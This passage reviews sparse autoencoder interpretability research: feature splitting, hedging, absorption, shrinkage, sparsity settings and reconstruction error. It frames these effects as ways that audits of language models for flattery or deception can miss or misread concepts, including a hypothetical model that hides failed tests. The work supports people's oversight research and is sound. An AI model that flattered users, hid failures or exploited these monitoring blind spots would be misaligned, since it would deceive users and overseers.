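Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, meaning a set of latents that is unique, complete and atomic. Atomic latents do not break down into smaller parts. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small with the same training text and sparsity penalty, doubling the number of latents each time from 768 to 98,304. They also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

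"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness with a method called stitching, which adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the squared error of the reconstruction. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If it rises, the stitched dictionary is probably counting the same information twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper sorts latents by their cosine with the nearest direction in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, latents with a cosine below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and the paper classes these as novel.

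By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. Adding latents below the threshold to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of these latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the closest directions in the smaller dictionary is only about 0.3. Chance differences between training runs probably explain few of the novel latents, since dictionaries of equal size matched on 94% of their latents. The count of 657 depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose by looking at where the error began to rise. They had to lower the threshold to 0.4 for the Gemma dictionaries.

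The other latents in the larger dictionaries resembled latents in the smaller ones, but some resembled several at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To find out whether such latents were combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E.

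They then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the original latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. These results are good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic. They are weaker evidence about the studied model's own units, because the second SAE, which produced the parts, explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and a different size or sparsity could have given different parts.

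Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic latents. They suggest trying several sizes for each task, but they have no method for determining the right one in advance. In their classification tests, the effect of size varied across datasets.

### When the dictionary is too small

Choosing a small dictionary to avoid splitting leads to the opposite fault, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call hedging. If a dictionary has too few latents for two correlated concepts, it mixes some of the second concept into the latent for the first instead of leaving the second out.

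One of their toy models shows why. Concept A occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with concept B on another 10%, while B never occurs without A. Both concepts have strength 1, their directions are at right angles, and the SAE has a single latent. If the latent points exactly along A, it reconstructs A perfectly but misses B, for an average squared error of 0.10. If it tilts toward B, with about 0.3 parts of B for each part of A, it reconstructs both imperfectly, but the average error falls to 0.07. One large miss counts more than several small ones when errors are squared, so training tilts the latent toward B.

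The tilted latent will still look like a detector for A, since A dominates its strongest examples. But if an audit text contains B without A, the latent takes about 30% of the value it would have for A alone, which an auditor could easily mistake for a weak trace of A. When two concepts are negatively correlated, hedging instead gives the latent for one a negative amount of the other, so the second concept lowers the reading. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent hedging between loosely correlated concepts, but it does not help when the concepts are negatively correlated or when one is a special case of the other.

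Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in Gemma-2-2B by training SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. They then added 64 new latents to each SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had included part of a concept that a new latent now represented, the old latent's direction should change along the new latent's direction. This change, minus the amount expected for random directions, was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank as dictionaries grew but never reached zero.

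They also added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent learned to fire on references to CSS, the style files that control how web pages look. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link to CSS files. Before the change, it had presumably been picking up CSS in general as well. The experiments stop at 65,536 latents and use models of one or two billion parameters, so it is unclear how much hedging remains in dictionaries with millions of latents for much larger models.

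### How size changes audit findings

Suppose an auditor runs a model on 10,000 tokens of conversation and ranks latents by the number of tokens on which they fire. Flattery is active on 900 of these tokens. A small dictionary has one latent for it. A large dictionary has five that never fire together: praise for writing (300 tokens), praise for ideas (250), agreement with opinions (200), compliments about character (100) and excessive thanks (50). The auditor has time to examine only latents that fire on at least 350 tokens.

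Flattery is on the list with the small dictionary but not with the large one, because even the most frequent of the five latents falls below the cut-off. The model flattered the user equally often in both cases. Lowering the cut-off puts flattery back on the list, but as several entries.

| Cut-off | Entries for flattery, small dictionary | Entries for flattery, large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 350 tokens | 1 | 0 |
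| 225 tokens | 1 | 2 |
| 75 tokens | 1 | 4 |

The auditor could group related latents before ranking them, but she would need a rule for which latents are related. The different cosine thresholds for GPT-2 and Gemma suggest that no fixed rule will suit every dictionary. Shi and colleagues also point out that an SAE can do well on the usual evaluations while splitting a single feature of the model into several latents, so she can't rule out splitting from good benchmark scores.

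An auditor learns little about a model by counting its features for flattery. In the same example, the count would have been one instead of five with the small dictionary. Comparing such counts between two models is even less informative if their dictionaries differ in size.

Feature splitting can also make auditors underestimate how common a behaviour is. Flattery is active on 9% of the tokens, but an auditor who finds only the most frequent latent in the large dictionary will estimate 3%. If she finds the top three, she will estimate 7.5%. She can add the counts here only because the five latents never fire together. If they overlapped, she would need to count the tokens on which at least one fires.

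Splitting can also increase false alarms. Anthropic's rule for Claude Mythos Preview flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each latent, so a concept covered by one latent has a false-alarm rate of about 1%. If five latents cover the concept and their high values occur independently, the rate rises to about 4.9%, and reviewers have nearly five times as many ordinary transcripts to check.

Some methods score latents from the model's weights, without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, estimate how strongly each latent would direct the next layer's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. They argue that splitting lowers these scores. If two latents share a direction that one latent used to have, and the first gets a fraction α of it, its raw attention score also falls to a fraction α of the original.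 Both latents may then fall below a fixed threshold that the original latent would have passed.

This argument is a little too simple because the method rescales every direction to a standard length before scoring it, so a shorter copy of the original latent would get the same score. Dilution can still occur if the new latents point in different directions. For example, if the original direction is the sum of two equal-length parts at right angles, each part has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. Each part then keeps about 71% of the original score, plus or minus the contribution of its component perpendicular to the original.

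Liu and Deng suggest that dilution partly explains a large gap in their results. On average across layers, 53.82% of latents passed their test for concentrated attention in dictionaries of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-9B, but only 9.75% passed in dictionaries of 32,768 for Llama-3.1-8B. The number of passing latents was also lower for Llama, at about 3,200 against 8,800, so the larger total cannot account for the whole gap. The models and the SAE designs differ too, and in a larger dictionary each latent competes with more others for attention in the test. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the gap is due to splitting.

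### Is size like magnification?

One defence of SAEs compares dictionary size to the magnification of a microscope. Low magnification shows tissue and high magnification shows cells, but neither is the correct setting, and the difference doesn't mean the microscope is faulty. On this view, an auditor should choose the size that suits her question and report it with the result. This seems partly right. The base64 case looks much like zooming in, and Leask and colleagues could move from one GPT-2 dictionary to the next size up by adding and swapping latents, with reconstruction improving on average as they did so.

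Nothing in the smaller dictionary closely matches the directions of the 657 novel latents, so they are not parts of broader latents there. Increasing dictionary size therefore differs from increasing magnification, where every cell visible at high power lies within a region already visible at low power. An auditor who starts with the small dictionary and searches the larger one only for finer versions of suspicious latents would never find the novel ones.

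Latents in a larger dictionary that have several counterparts in a smaller one are a less serious problem. A latent for blue squares, for example, could correspond to both a latent for blue things and a latent for squares. Such a latent may still be a special case of each broader latent, but it can't be traced back to just one.

Hedging fits the microscope analogy less well, because a small dictionary merges concepts that occur together, even if their directions are at right angles, while a blurred image merges things that are close together. A small dictionary can also subtract one concept from another. Changing the dictionary size therefore changes more than the level of detail, and an auditor can't assume that findings at one size will carry over to another.

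The auditor can check this for a particular finding by running both dictionaries on the same texts. For each relevant latent in the large dictionary, she can calculate the share of its active tokens on which the supposed parent in the small dictionary also fires. A low share means the parent misses part of the concept, but a high share is less conclusive. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of overlap within single dictionaries and found a latent for times of day and days of the week that appeared to be the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it fired weakly on those words. They also found a latent with no clear meaning that fired on 20% of tokens, and so appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents. The auditor should therefore also compare the directions of the two latents.

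### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

If ordinary training breaks up hierarchies, another option is to change it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced the Matryoshka design, which protects broad latents by training nested portions of the dictionary to each reconstruct the input on their own. If "dog" is in the first portion and "labrador" is only in a later one, the first portion's reconstruction gets worse when "dog" fails to activate on labradors.

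Martin-Linares and Ling report that the Matryoshka design substantially reduced splitting, absorption and the merging of independent concepts in Gemma-2-2B on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. However, its inner portions are in effect small dictionaries, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues found that hedging and absorption push a broad latent's encoder in opposite directions, and tried to make the two effects cancel by giving the smaller portions less weight. When they weighted each portion's error at about 0.75 times that of the next larger one, the SAEs did better on several tests than either the standard Matryoshka design or an ordinary SAE. But a single weight per portion can't balance every latent, and a different weighting worked better on one test for reasons they could not explain.

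Cao and colleagues link each narrow latent to a broad one within the dictionary, giving auditors information that nested portions alone do not provide. Each latent below the top level has a parent and can fire only when that parent fires. If a latent stops firing during training, it is moved to another parent. In their comparison on GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of about 24,000 latents, this design roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, reconstructed activations more accurately, and produced many more parent-child pairs that passed a check on both overlap and direction. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a method based on an algorithm that selects latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over. In the same comparison, this method had the most accurate reconstructions but did worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on splitting and absorption.

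A tree would fix the flattery example if it had a general flattery latent with the five specific ones below it. The parent would have to fire on all 900 tokens, so it would clear the cut-off of 350, and the auditor could look at its children for detail. But if the parent fails to fire on an unusual kind of flattery, the SAE also sets all its children to zero, even one that would otherwise have fired, and the auditor could miss the case. The design also leaves more latents dead than the others do, and some of the parents and children it pairs are barely related. Because the SAE forces children to fire only with their parents, that pattern is not evidence that the model organises its concepts in the same way.

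## How the sparsity penalty changes what a feature reports

Two dictionaries of the same size can also give different readings, because the trainer chooses the strength of the sparsity penalty as well as the number of latents. The penalty keeps the list of active latents short enough for an auditor to read, but it also lowers the readings and can change which cases a latent covers.

### The smallest signal a latent reports

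Take a single latent whose direction has length one. Suppose an activation contains an amount *x* of that direction and nothing else, and the SAE gives the latent the value *z*. With an L1 penalty, the training loss on this token is

(*x* − *z*)² + λ*z*

The slope of this expression with respect to *z* is −2(*x* − *z*) + λ, which is zero at *z* = *x* − λ/2. Since a latent can't go below zero, the best value is

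*z* = max(0, *x* − λ/2)

With λ at 0.4, a signal of 1 is read as 0.8, a signal of 0.5 as 0.3, and a signal of 0.2 or less as zero. The detection limit is therefore λ/2, and running more prompts does not lower this limit. If the model represented a concept at a strength of 0.15 on every token of every transcript, this latent would never fire.

The sparsity penalty lowers the reading of every signal above the limit by the same amount, which researchers call shrinkage. This distorts comparisons. For example, a signal of 1 is twice as strong as a signal of 0.5, but its reading is nearly three times as high.

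The formula gives the ideal value for each token, but a real encoder is one fixed function for all tokens, so its output can differ from the ideal. In the earlier worked example, with λ at 0.5, the ideal value for the "questions" latent was 0.05, and the encoder returned zero. Still, real SAEs do shrink their readings. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that reconstructions from L1-trained SAEs were systematically shorter than unbiased ones would be, and that the bias grew with λ. Scaling the readings back up afterwards doesn't fully correct the problem, because the penalty can also push the latents' directions away from where they should be.

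A detection limit can be useful because a weak value may be interference from another concept. If two directions have a cosine of 0.15, a concept of strength 1 along one of them adds 0.15 to a simple readout along the other. A limit of 0.2 removes this false signal. Shi and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in toy models of superposition, where a nonlinear readout suppresses small interference but also shrinks the real values. If an auditor is looking for a faint trace of hostility, the SAE may not be able to distinguish it from interference.

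### Designs without shrinkage

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' Gated SAE splits the usual encoder into two parts. One determines whether a latent is active, the other estimates its value, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first. In the one-latent case, the latent is still active only when the signal exceeds λ/2, but its value is then the full signal. On the models they tested, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs to reconstruct similarly well. In a blinded comparison, people found Gated SAE latents about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary SAEs.

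JumpReLU SAEs usually use a fixed penalty, λ, for each active latent. Keeping a lone latent at its full value *x* adds λ to the loss, and dropping it adds *x*² in reconstruction error, so the latent should fire when *x* is greater than √λ. This λ is not comparable to an L1 weight. A fixed penalty of 0.04 gives the same threshold of 0.2 as an L1 weight of 0.4.

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs do not penalize activation size. After training a BatchTopK SAE, developers usually give all latents one fixed threshold, so a latent's detection limit no longer depends on how strongly other latents activate.

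The table shows how the designs would ideally report three signals, each on its own token.

| Design | Signal of 1 | Signal of 0.5 | Signal of 0.15 | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, λ = 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | λ/2 |
| Gated, λ = 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | λ/2 |
| JumpReLU, fixed charge of 0.04 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | √λ |
| TopK | 1 or 0 | 0.5 or 0 | 0.15 or 0 | the *k*-th largest value on the token |

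The newer designs remove shrinkage but keep a detection limit. An auditor can therefore trust the relative size of two readings from the same latent somewhat more than with an L1 penalty, but a zero reading is no easier to interpret.

### A false finding about fine-tuning

Shrinkage can make it look as if fine-tuning created a concept that the original model already had. Auditors often want to know what fine-tuning added to a model, since that may be when a hidden behaviour entered. A crosscoder is a type of SAE built for this comparison. It is trained on activations from both the original and the fine-tuned model, and it has one shared set of latents, each with a separate direction for each model. If a latent's direction for the original model has a length near zero, auditors may conclude that the concept came from fine-tuning.

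A crosscoder latent can look unique to the fine-tuned model when it is not. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) attributes some of these cases to the L1 penalty.

The formula for shrinkage suggests one way a crosscoder can make an old concept look new. Suppose that whenever a concept occurs, it has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the original, and that the sparsity penalty applies separately to the latent's contribution to each model. With λ at 0.4, the best contribution is 0.8 for the fine-tuned model and zero for the original. The concept then appears to be new, although fine-tuning only strengthened it. An auditor who trusted this result would search the fine-tuning data for the origin of a concept the original model already had.

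In this example, the missing 0.15 is in the original model's reconstruction error. Before calling a concept new, the auditor can check whether that error contains the latent's direction on tokens where the latent fires. She could also remove this particular incentive by using a crosscoder trained without a penalty on the size of a contribution.

### How a general latent loses cases

The sparsity penalty also rewards absorption, in which a general latent stays silent on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. Suppose a general concept occurs alone on 8% of tokens and together with a specific one on another 2%, and the specific concept never occurs without the general one. Both have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. If each has its own latent, the average penalty is

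0.08 × λ + 0.02 × 2λ = 0.12λ

The dictionary can instead fold the general direction into the specific latent and keep the general latent silent whenever the specific one fires. One latent is then enough on every token:

0.08 × λ + 0.02 × λ = 0.10λ

The reconstruction is equally good. If every direction must have length one, the combined latent needs a value of √2 and the total penalty is 0.108λ, which is still less than 0.12λ.

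Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prove in *A is for Absorption* that each step toward this arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. If a share δ of the general direction has moved into the specific latent, the penalty in the example is (0.12 − 0.02δ)λ, which falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1 for any λ above zero. Lowering λ therefore weakens the incentive for absorption but doesn't remove it. TopK SAEs have no λ, but absorption frees a place among the *k* active latents for one that reconstructs something else. Chanin and colleagues also found clear absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE.

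In the example, the general latent now misses 20% of its cases, all of one kind. An auditor might test for deception with five prompts in which a model hides a failed test. If a latent for hidden test failures has absorbed that part of deception, the deception latent will not activate on any of the five. If misses were independent, the chance of five in a row would be about 0.03%. A recall of 80%, measured on a broad sample, would not reveal the problem to her.

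Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general concept in their toy model, the general latent read 1.00 when the concept occurred alone at full strength. When the specific concept was also present, the latent read 0.22 with the general concept at full strength and zero with it at 0.75. So the detection limit for one concept can depend on which other concepts are in the text.

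Their best-known example from a real model concerns spelling. In one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short". A second latent fires on forms of "short". Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with that of a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the second latent made the model much less able to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers removed the probe's direction from that latent beforehand, switching it off had no significant effect. An auditor watching the first latent would therefore have missed that the model represents "short" as starting with S.

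To measure how often absorption happens, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that a probe classified correctly but for which none of the first-letter latents activated. They counted such a word as absorbed if a single other latent clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction overlapped with the probe's. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets for Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. These rates are probably underestimates, because the count leaves out partial absorption and cases in which several latents absorb the feature together. But first letters are an unusually easy concept to check, and the rates may not carry over to something like deception, where it is hard to list the special cases.

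### Too few or too many active latents

The weight λ, or *k* in the TopK designs, determines L0, the average number of active latents. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a trade-off with no correct value, since fewer active latents are easier to read and more give a better reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 does have a correct value, the average number of concepts active in the model.

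The first experiment used artificial activations built from five known concepts. Each concept occurred on 40% of tokens, so two were active on average, and one of them, the shared concept, tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each contained some of the shared concept, even though training started from the correct solution. When the shared concept tended to occur without the others, each of the four latents contained a negative amount of it. This is a form of hedging, caused here by too few active latents instead of too small a dictionary.

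The consequences for an audit are the same as with a small dictionary. Negative mixtures are a particular risk because they lower a reading when two rarely paired concepts appear together, and auditors tend to try unusual combinations.

The usual measure of quality, reconstruction error at equal sparsity, favors SAEs with this fault over correct ones. In a larger simulation with 50 concepts, 11 of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE with exactly the right directions and allowed it an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while an SAE trained at the same L0 had mixed latents but an error of only 2.73.

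Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training will move away from it. This happens because some active concept has no firing latent to represent it, and a latent that does fire can reduce the error by including a little of that concept. The proof covers a simplified SAE without biases and derives only positive mixtures, so the evidence for negative mixtures comes only from the experiments.

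An L0 that is too high also produces mixed latents, but many latents stay correct, whereas an L0 that was too low affected every latent in the simulation. An L0 that starts too high is also easier to correct during training. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to the correct 11 learned the right concepts, while those that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully learned them.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from how similar the latents' directions are. When many latents contain some of the same concept, their directions are more alike, so the researchers looked for the L0 at which the average absolute cosine between all pairs of directions was lowest. In the simulations, this was the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and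 probes built from the latents also did best at an L0 of around 200. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, which would make mixed latents common in the dictionaries that auditors are most likely to download.

In the spelling experiments, Chanin and colleagues got the cleanest first-letter latents from Gemma Scope at a lower L0, 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The two studies used different SAE designs and different tests. The spelling study scored a single latent on a simple concept, while the other combined 16 latents on a wide range of tasks. The spelling results also varied by letter, with rare letters such as Z doing best at the lowest L0. In general, sparser dictionaries gave latents with few false alarms and many misses, while denser ones gave latents with many false alarms and few misses.

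A single L0 may not suit a whole dictionary. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed. They suspect the setting was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, performed better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0. In the simulation, they also came close to the correct L0 over a wide range of λ values.

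### Two attempts to map the effect of λ

If theory could predict which concepts a given λ would merge, auditors could work out what a dictionary is likely to miss. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives such a prediction for a family of concepts, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear. In its model, each specific concept is the sum of the general direction, which has length one, and a part of its own, which has length α. These parts are at right angles to one another and to the general direction. On a given token, *k* of the specific concepts are active, and each active latent adds λ to the SAE's loss.

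Using one latent per specific concept reconstructs the activation perfectly and costs λ*k*. Using only a general latent costs λ, but loses the *k* individual parts, for an error of α²*k*. The general latent is cheaper when λ is above

λ = α²*k* / (*k* − 1)

With α at 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 for two active concepts and 0.375 for three, and it approaches α², or 0.25, as *k* grows. If only one specific concept is active, the general latent never replaces the specific one. Zhang and colleagues call this replacement absorption, but it is the reverse of what happened to "short", because here the general latent remains and the specific ones disappear. An auditor would see a strong reading for deception but could not tell which kinds were involved.

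The formula matched a direct comparison of losses in all 30 simulated settings, but this mostly checks the algebra, since both use the same losses. TopK SAEs trained on simulated data are a better test, and they switched about where the formula predicts in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which all had large families, the SAEs kept a general latent alongside specific ones.

The evidence from a language model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test on SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small open model, using 50 families of nouns. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower and got +0.41, which they traced to differences in family size. They then developed another measure, based on the directions in the dictionary, and fixed its definition before testing it on new families. It gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. This suggests that the theory captures something about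 how dictionaries represent families, but the measure was chosen after the first one failed. The study also used TopK SAEs, which have no λ, so it doesn't show that a trainer can use the boundary to choose λ.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested the more basic question of whether any λ leads an SAE to the right concepts. Plascencia simulated 64-dimensional activations from 256 known concepts, some of which occurred only with a partner. Plascencia then trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty, covering five values of λ, and counted a dictionary as recovered if every concept had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to it.

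None of the 200 SAEs succeeded. Together they found only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches between a concept and a latent, although their reconstructions were almost perfect. At a dictionary size of 256, a middle λ of 0.003 worked best. The typical concept's closest latent had a cosine of 0.73 at that setting, compared with 0.47 at the lowest λ and 0.58 at the highest. Even so, about 115 latents were active on an average token that contained only six concepts. Training for twice as long made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with the more usual small random batches, also failed, though a third of them had too few latents to succeed.

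Plascencia packed four concepts into each dimension, while the simulations in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recovered every concept gave 50 non-overlapping concepts 100 dimensions. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. Plascencia also used only the original L1 design, and the penalties may have been too weak. With that study's version of the loss, the highest λ lowers a lone signal by only 0.01, and the real signals were between 1 and 2. A stronger penalty or a newer design might do better, but the results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly with directions that mostly match nothing in the model.

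The 200 SAEs also never merged a concept with its partner, although the theory of absorption suggests they would. Training evidently does not always find the dictionary with the lowest theoretical loss. The measurements on Gemma are therefore better evidence for absorption in real models than the proof is.

### Latents that fire too often

A fixed penalty per active latent controls the average firing rate but not how that rate is spread over the dictionary. Two latents that each fire on 20% of tokens incur the same total penalty as one that fires on 1% and another that fires on 39%. JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries contain some latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and these often have no clear meaning. In an audit tool that ranks latents by value or frequency, they can displace latents that the auditor needs to see.

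Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried adding a charge that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate. If *f* is the rate and *s* sets where the extra charge starts to dominate, a latent costs an amount proportional to

*f* + *f*²/*s*

With *s* at 10%, the total penalty is 1.2 for the two latents that each fire on 20% of tokens, and about 1.9 for the pair that fire on 1% and 39%. The penalty for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens is only a tenth higher than before, so the change barely affects most of the dictionary.

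The researchers trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B with this penalty. It removed most of the very frequent latents, and reconstruction was only slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty. Labels also tended to predict the latents' values better when they gave frequent latents more weight in the average.

Smith and colleagues are unsure whether this is an improvement. The frequent latents may represent something real that nobody has yet interpreted, or the penalty may break each one into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret. The first possibility is more worrying for an audit. A disposition that affects everything a model writes, such as a constant tendency to please, might well appear as a latent that fires on a large share of tokens, and the penalty discourages the autoencoder from keeping such a latent.

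### Is there a principled way to set the penalty?

Several methods give partial guidance on λ, but none gives the right value for a real model. The average cosine between directions is probably the most practical, because it needs no labelled examples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the curve was almost flat over a wide range of higher values, so its lowest point was little help in choosing L0. The two researchers also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked very well in simulations but needed a lot of tuning on real models.

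Another approach, borrowed from information theory, is to choose the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations. However, it can only compare SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, and changing L0 at a fixed dictionary size changes that error. A third design chooses the number of active latents separately for each token, adding latents until their combined size matches that of the activation. It has its own loss setting that may affect L0, and it tends to activate far more latents than people find practical. To use the boundary from *HiPACE*, the trainer would have to know α and *k* for each family of concepts, which are among the things the SAE is supposed to reveal.

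A trainer who has labelled examples of a concept can choose the L0 whose latents detect it best. That is reasonable for auditing that concept, but the spelling results suggest that the same L0 may be wrong for other concepts. This method also requires labels in advance, which SAEs were meant to make unnecessary.

An auditor who can't determine the right setting can still check whether her conclusion depends on it. Gemma Scope includes dictionaries of the same size for the same layer at several levels of L0, so she can repeat a reading on the models it covers without training anything. Suppose a deception latent doesn't fire on a suspicious transcript at an L0 of 50, but its counterpart fires at 200. The sparser dictionary may have cut off a weak signal or moved it into a more specific latent, or the denser one's latent may have fired without any deception present. She can begin to distinguish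 these explanations by checking which other latents fire in the sparser dictionary and whether their directions overlap with that of the deception latent. She should also run the denser dictionary on similar transcripts that contain no deception.

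## Reconstruction error and the choice of training text

When an auditor finds no latent for a concept, even after trying several dictionary sizes and levels of L0, the model may not represent the concept, the concept may lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or the SAE's training text may have contained too little of it. An auditor can't rule out the last two explanations from the scores that developers usually publish with a dictionary.

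### Why a high explained variance is not enough

The error vector is the difference between an activation and its reconstruction:

**e** = **x** − **x̂**

In the earlier worked example, **e** was (0, 0, 0.3), and it held the only sign of a question in the text.

Explained variance compares the average squared length of these error vectors over many tokens with *V*, the average squared distance of activations from their mean.

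Suppose a concept occurs on 1 token in 10,000, and its direction is orthogonal to everything else in the activation. On that token it is as strong as a typical activation's deviation from the mean, so its squared strength is *V*, the variance of the activations. If the SAE omits the concept, the squared error rises by *V* on that token only, so the mean squared error rises by *V*/10,000, or 0.01% of the variance. The fraction of variance explained falls from, for example, 0.8000 to 0.7999. The unexplained 20% could include 2,000 such concepts.

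Training minimises the same average error, so adding a latent for the rare concept improves the objective just as little. A latent for an equally strong concept that occurs on 1 token in 100 reduces the error a hundred times as much. The rare concept would still appear about 50,000 times in 500 million tokens of training text, so a shortage of examples isn't the problem. Templeton and colleagues saw this effect of frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet, where how often a city or chemical element appears in text predicted fairly well whether a dictionary would have a latent for it.

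The loss is easy to see, however, on a token where the concept occurs. If the error is normally about 0.2*V*, it rises to 1.2*V* there, six times the usual amount. An auditor who measures error on individual tokens may therefore notice a loss that they would miss in the average.

### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vectors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They took about 247,000 activations from general text and fitted a table of weights, *B*, that predicts each token's error from its activation. This splits the error into two parts:

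linear error = *B***x**

nonlinear error = **e** − *B***x**

If the SAE in the worked example had no latent for the third number, its error on every token would be (0, 0, third number), and a linear formula would predict this error perfectly. Concepts without a latent should therefore appear mostly in the linear part of the error, at least if their directions don't overlap much with the ones the SAE has learned. The nonlinear part is harder to interpret, but it may come largely from the SAE itself, for example when an active latent has slightly the wrong value or direction.

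The linear formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. Shrinkage can't account for most of this. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but the cosine between the formula's predictions and the activations was only about 0.5. It would have been close to 1 if the formula had only been correcting the reconstructions' length.

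The two parts respond differently to dictionary size. The table gives the shares of variance implied by the curves that Engels and colleagues fitted to one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 held near 60.

| Dictionary size | Total unexplained | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 18.6% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

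Making the dictionary 64 times larger roughly halves the linear error and leaves the nonlinear error unchanged. The researchers infer that features the SAE has not yet learned must be in the linear part, since only that part shrinks as the dictionary grows. Extrapolating this trend suggests that some linear error would remain at any dictionary size, perhaps because part of the activation is not a sparse sum of directions. The nonlinear error did fall when they allowed more active latents, and in some other layers it also fell slightly with dictionary size.

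Other evidence modestly supports the split. When the researchers trained a new SAE on each part, the SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. Labels for the linear-error SAE's latents were also about five percentage points more accurate. In a simulation, noise added to the SAE's output appeared mainly as nonlinear error, and noise added to the activation mainly as linear error. But when they repeated the simulation with random directions instead of an SAE's, the method gave wrong results even without noise. An auditor can treat a large linear error as a hint that concepts are missing, but she can't use the split to count them.

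Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error affect what the model does. The usual test replaces the activation with its reconstruction and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token (the increase in next-token loss). Adding back either part recovered some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part perhaps recovered slightly more than expected. So an auditor can't dismiss the nonlinear part as harmless noise. However, the result doesn't prove that the nonlinear part contains missing concepts, because a wrong value for a latent the SAE already has would also disturb the model's predictions.

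Improving the encoder also has limited benefit. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and used a slower search to choose the latent values for each token. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and hardly changed the nonlinear error.

The most useful finding for audits is probably that large SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as small ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared errors by a constant therefore predicted a large SAE's errors well. An auditor who sees unusually high error on a suspicious prompt should not expect a larger SAE of the same kind to fix it.

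### A test with known features

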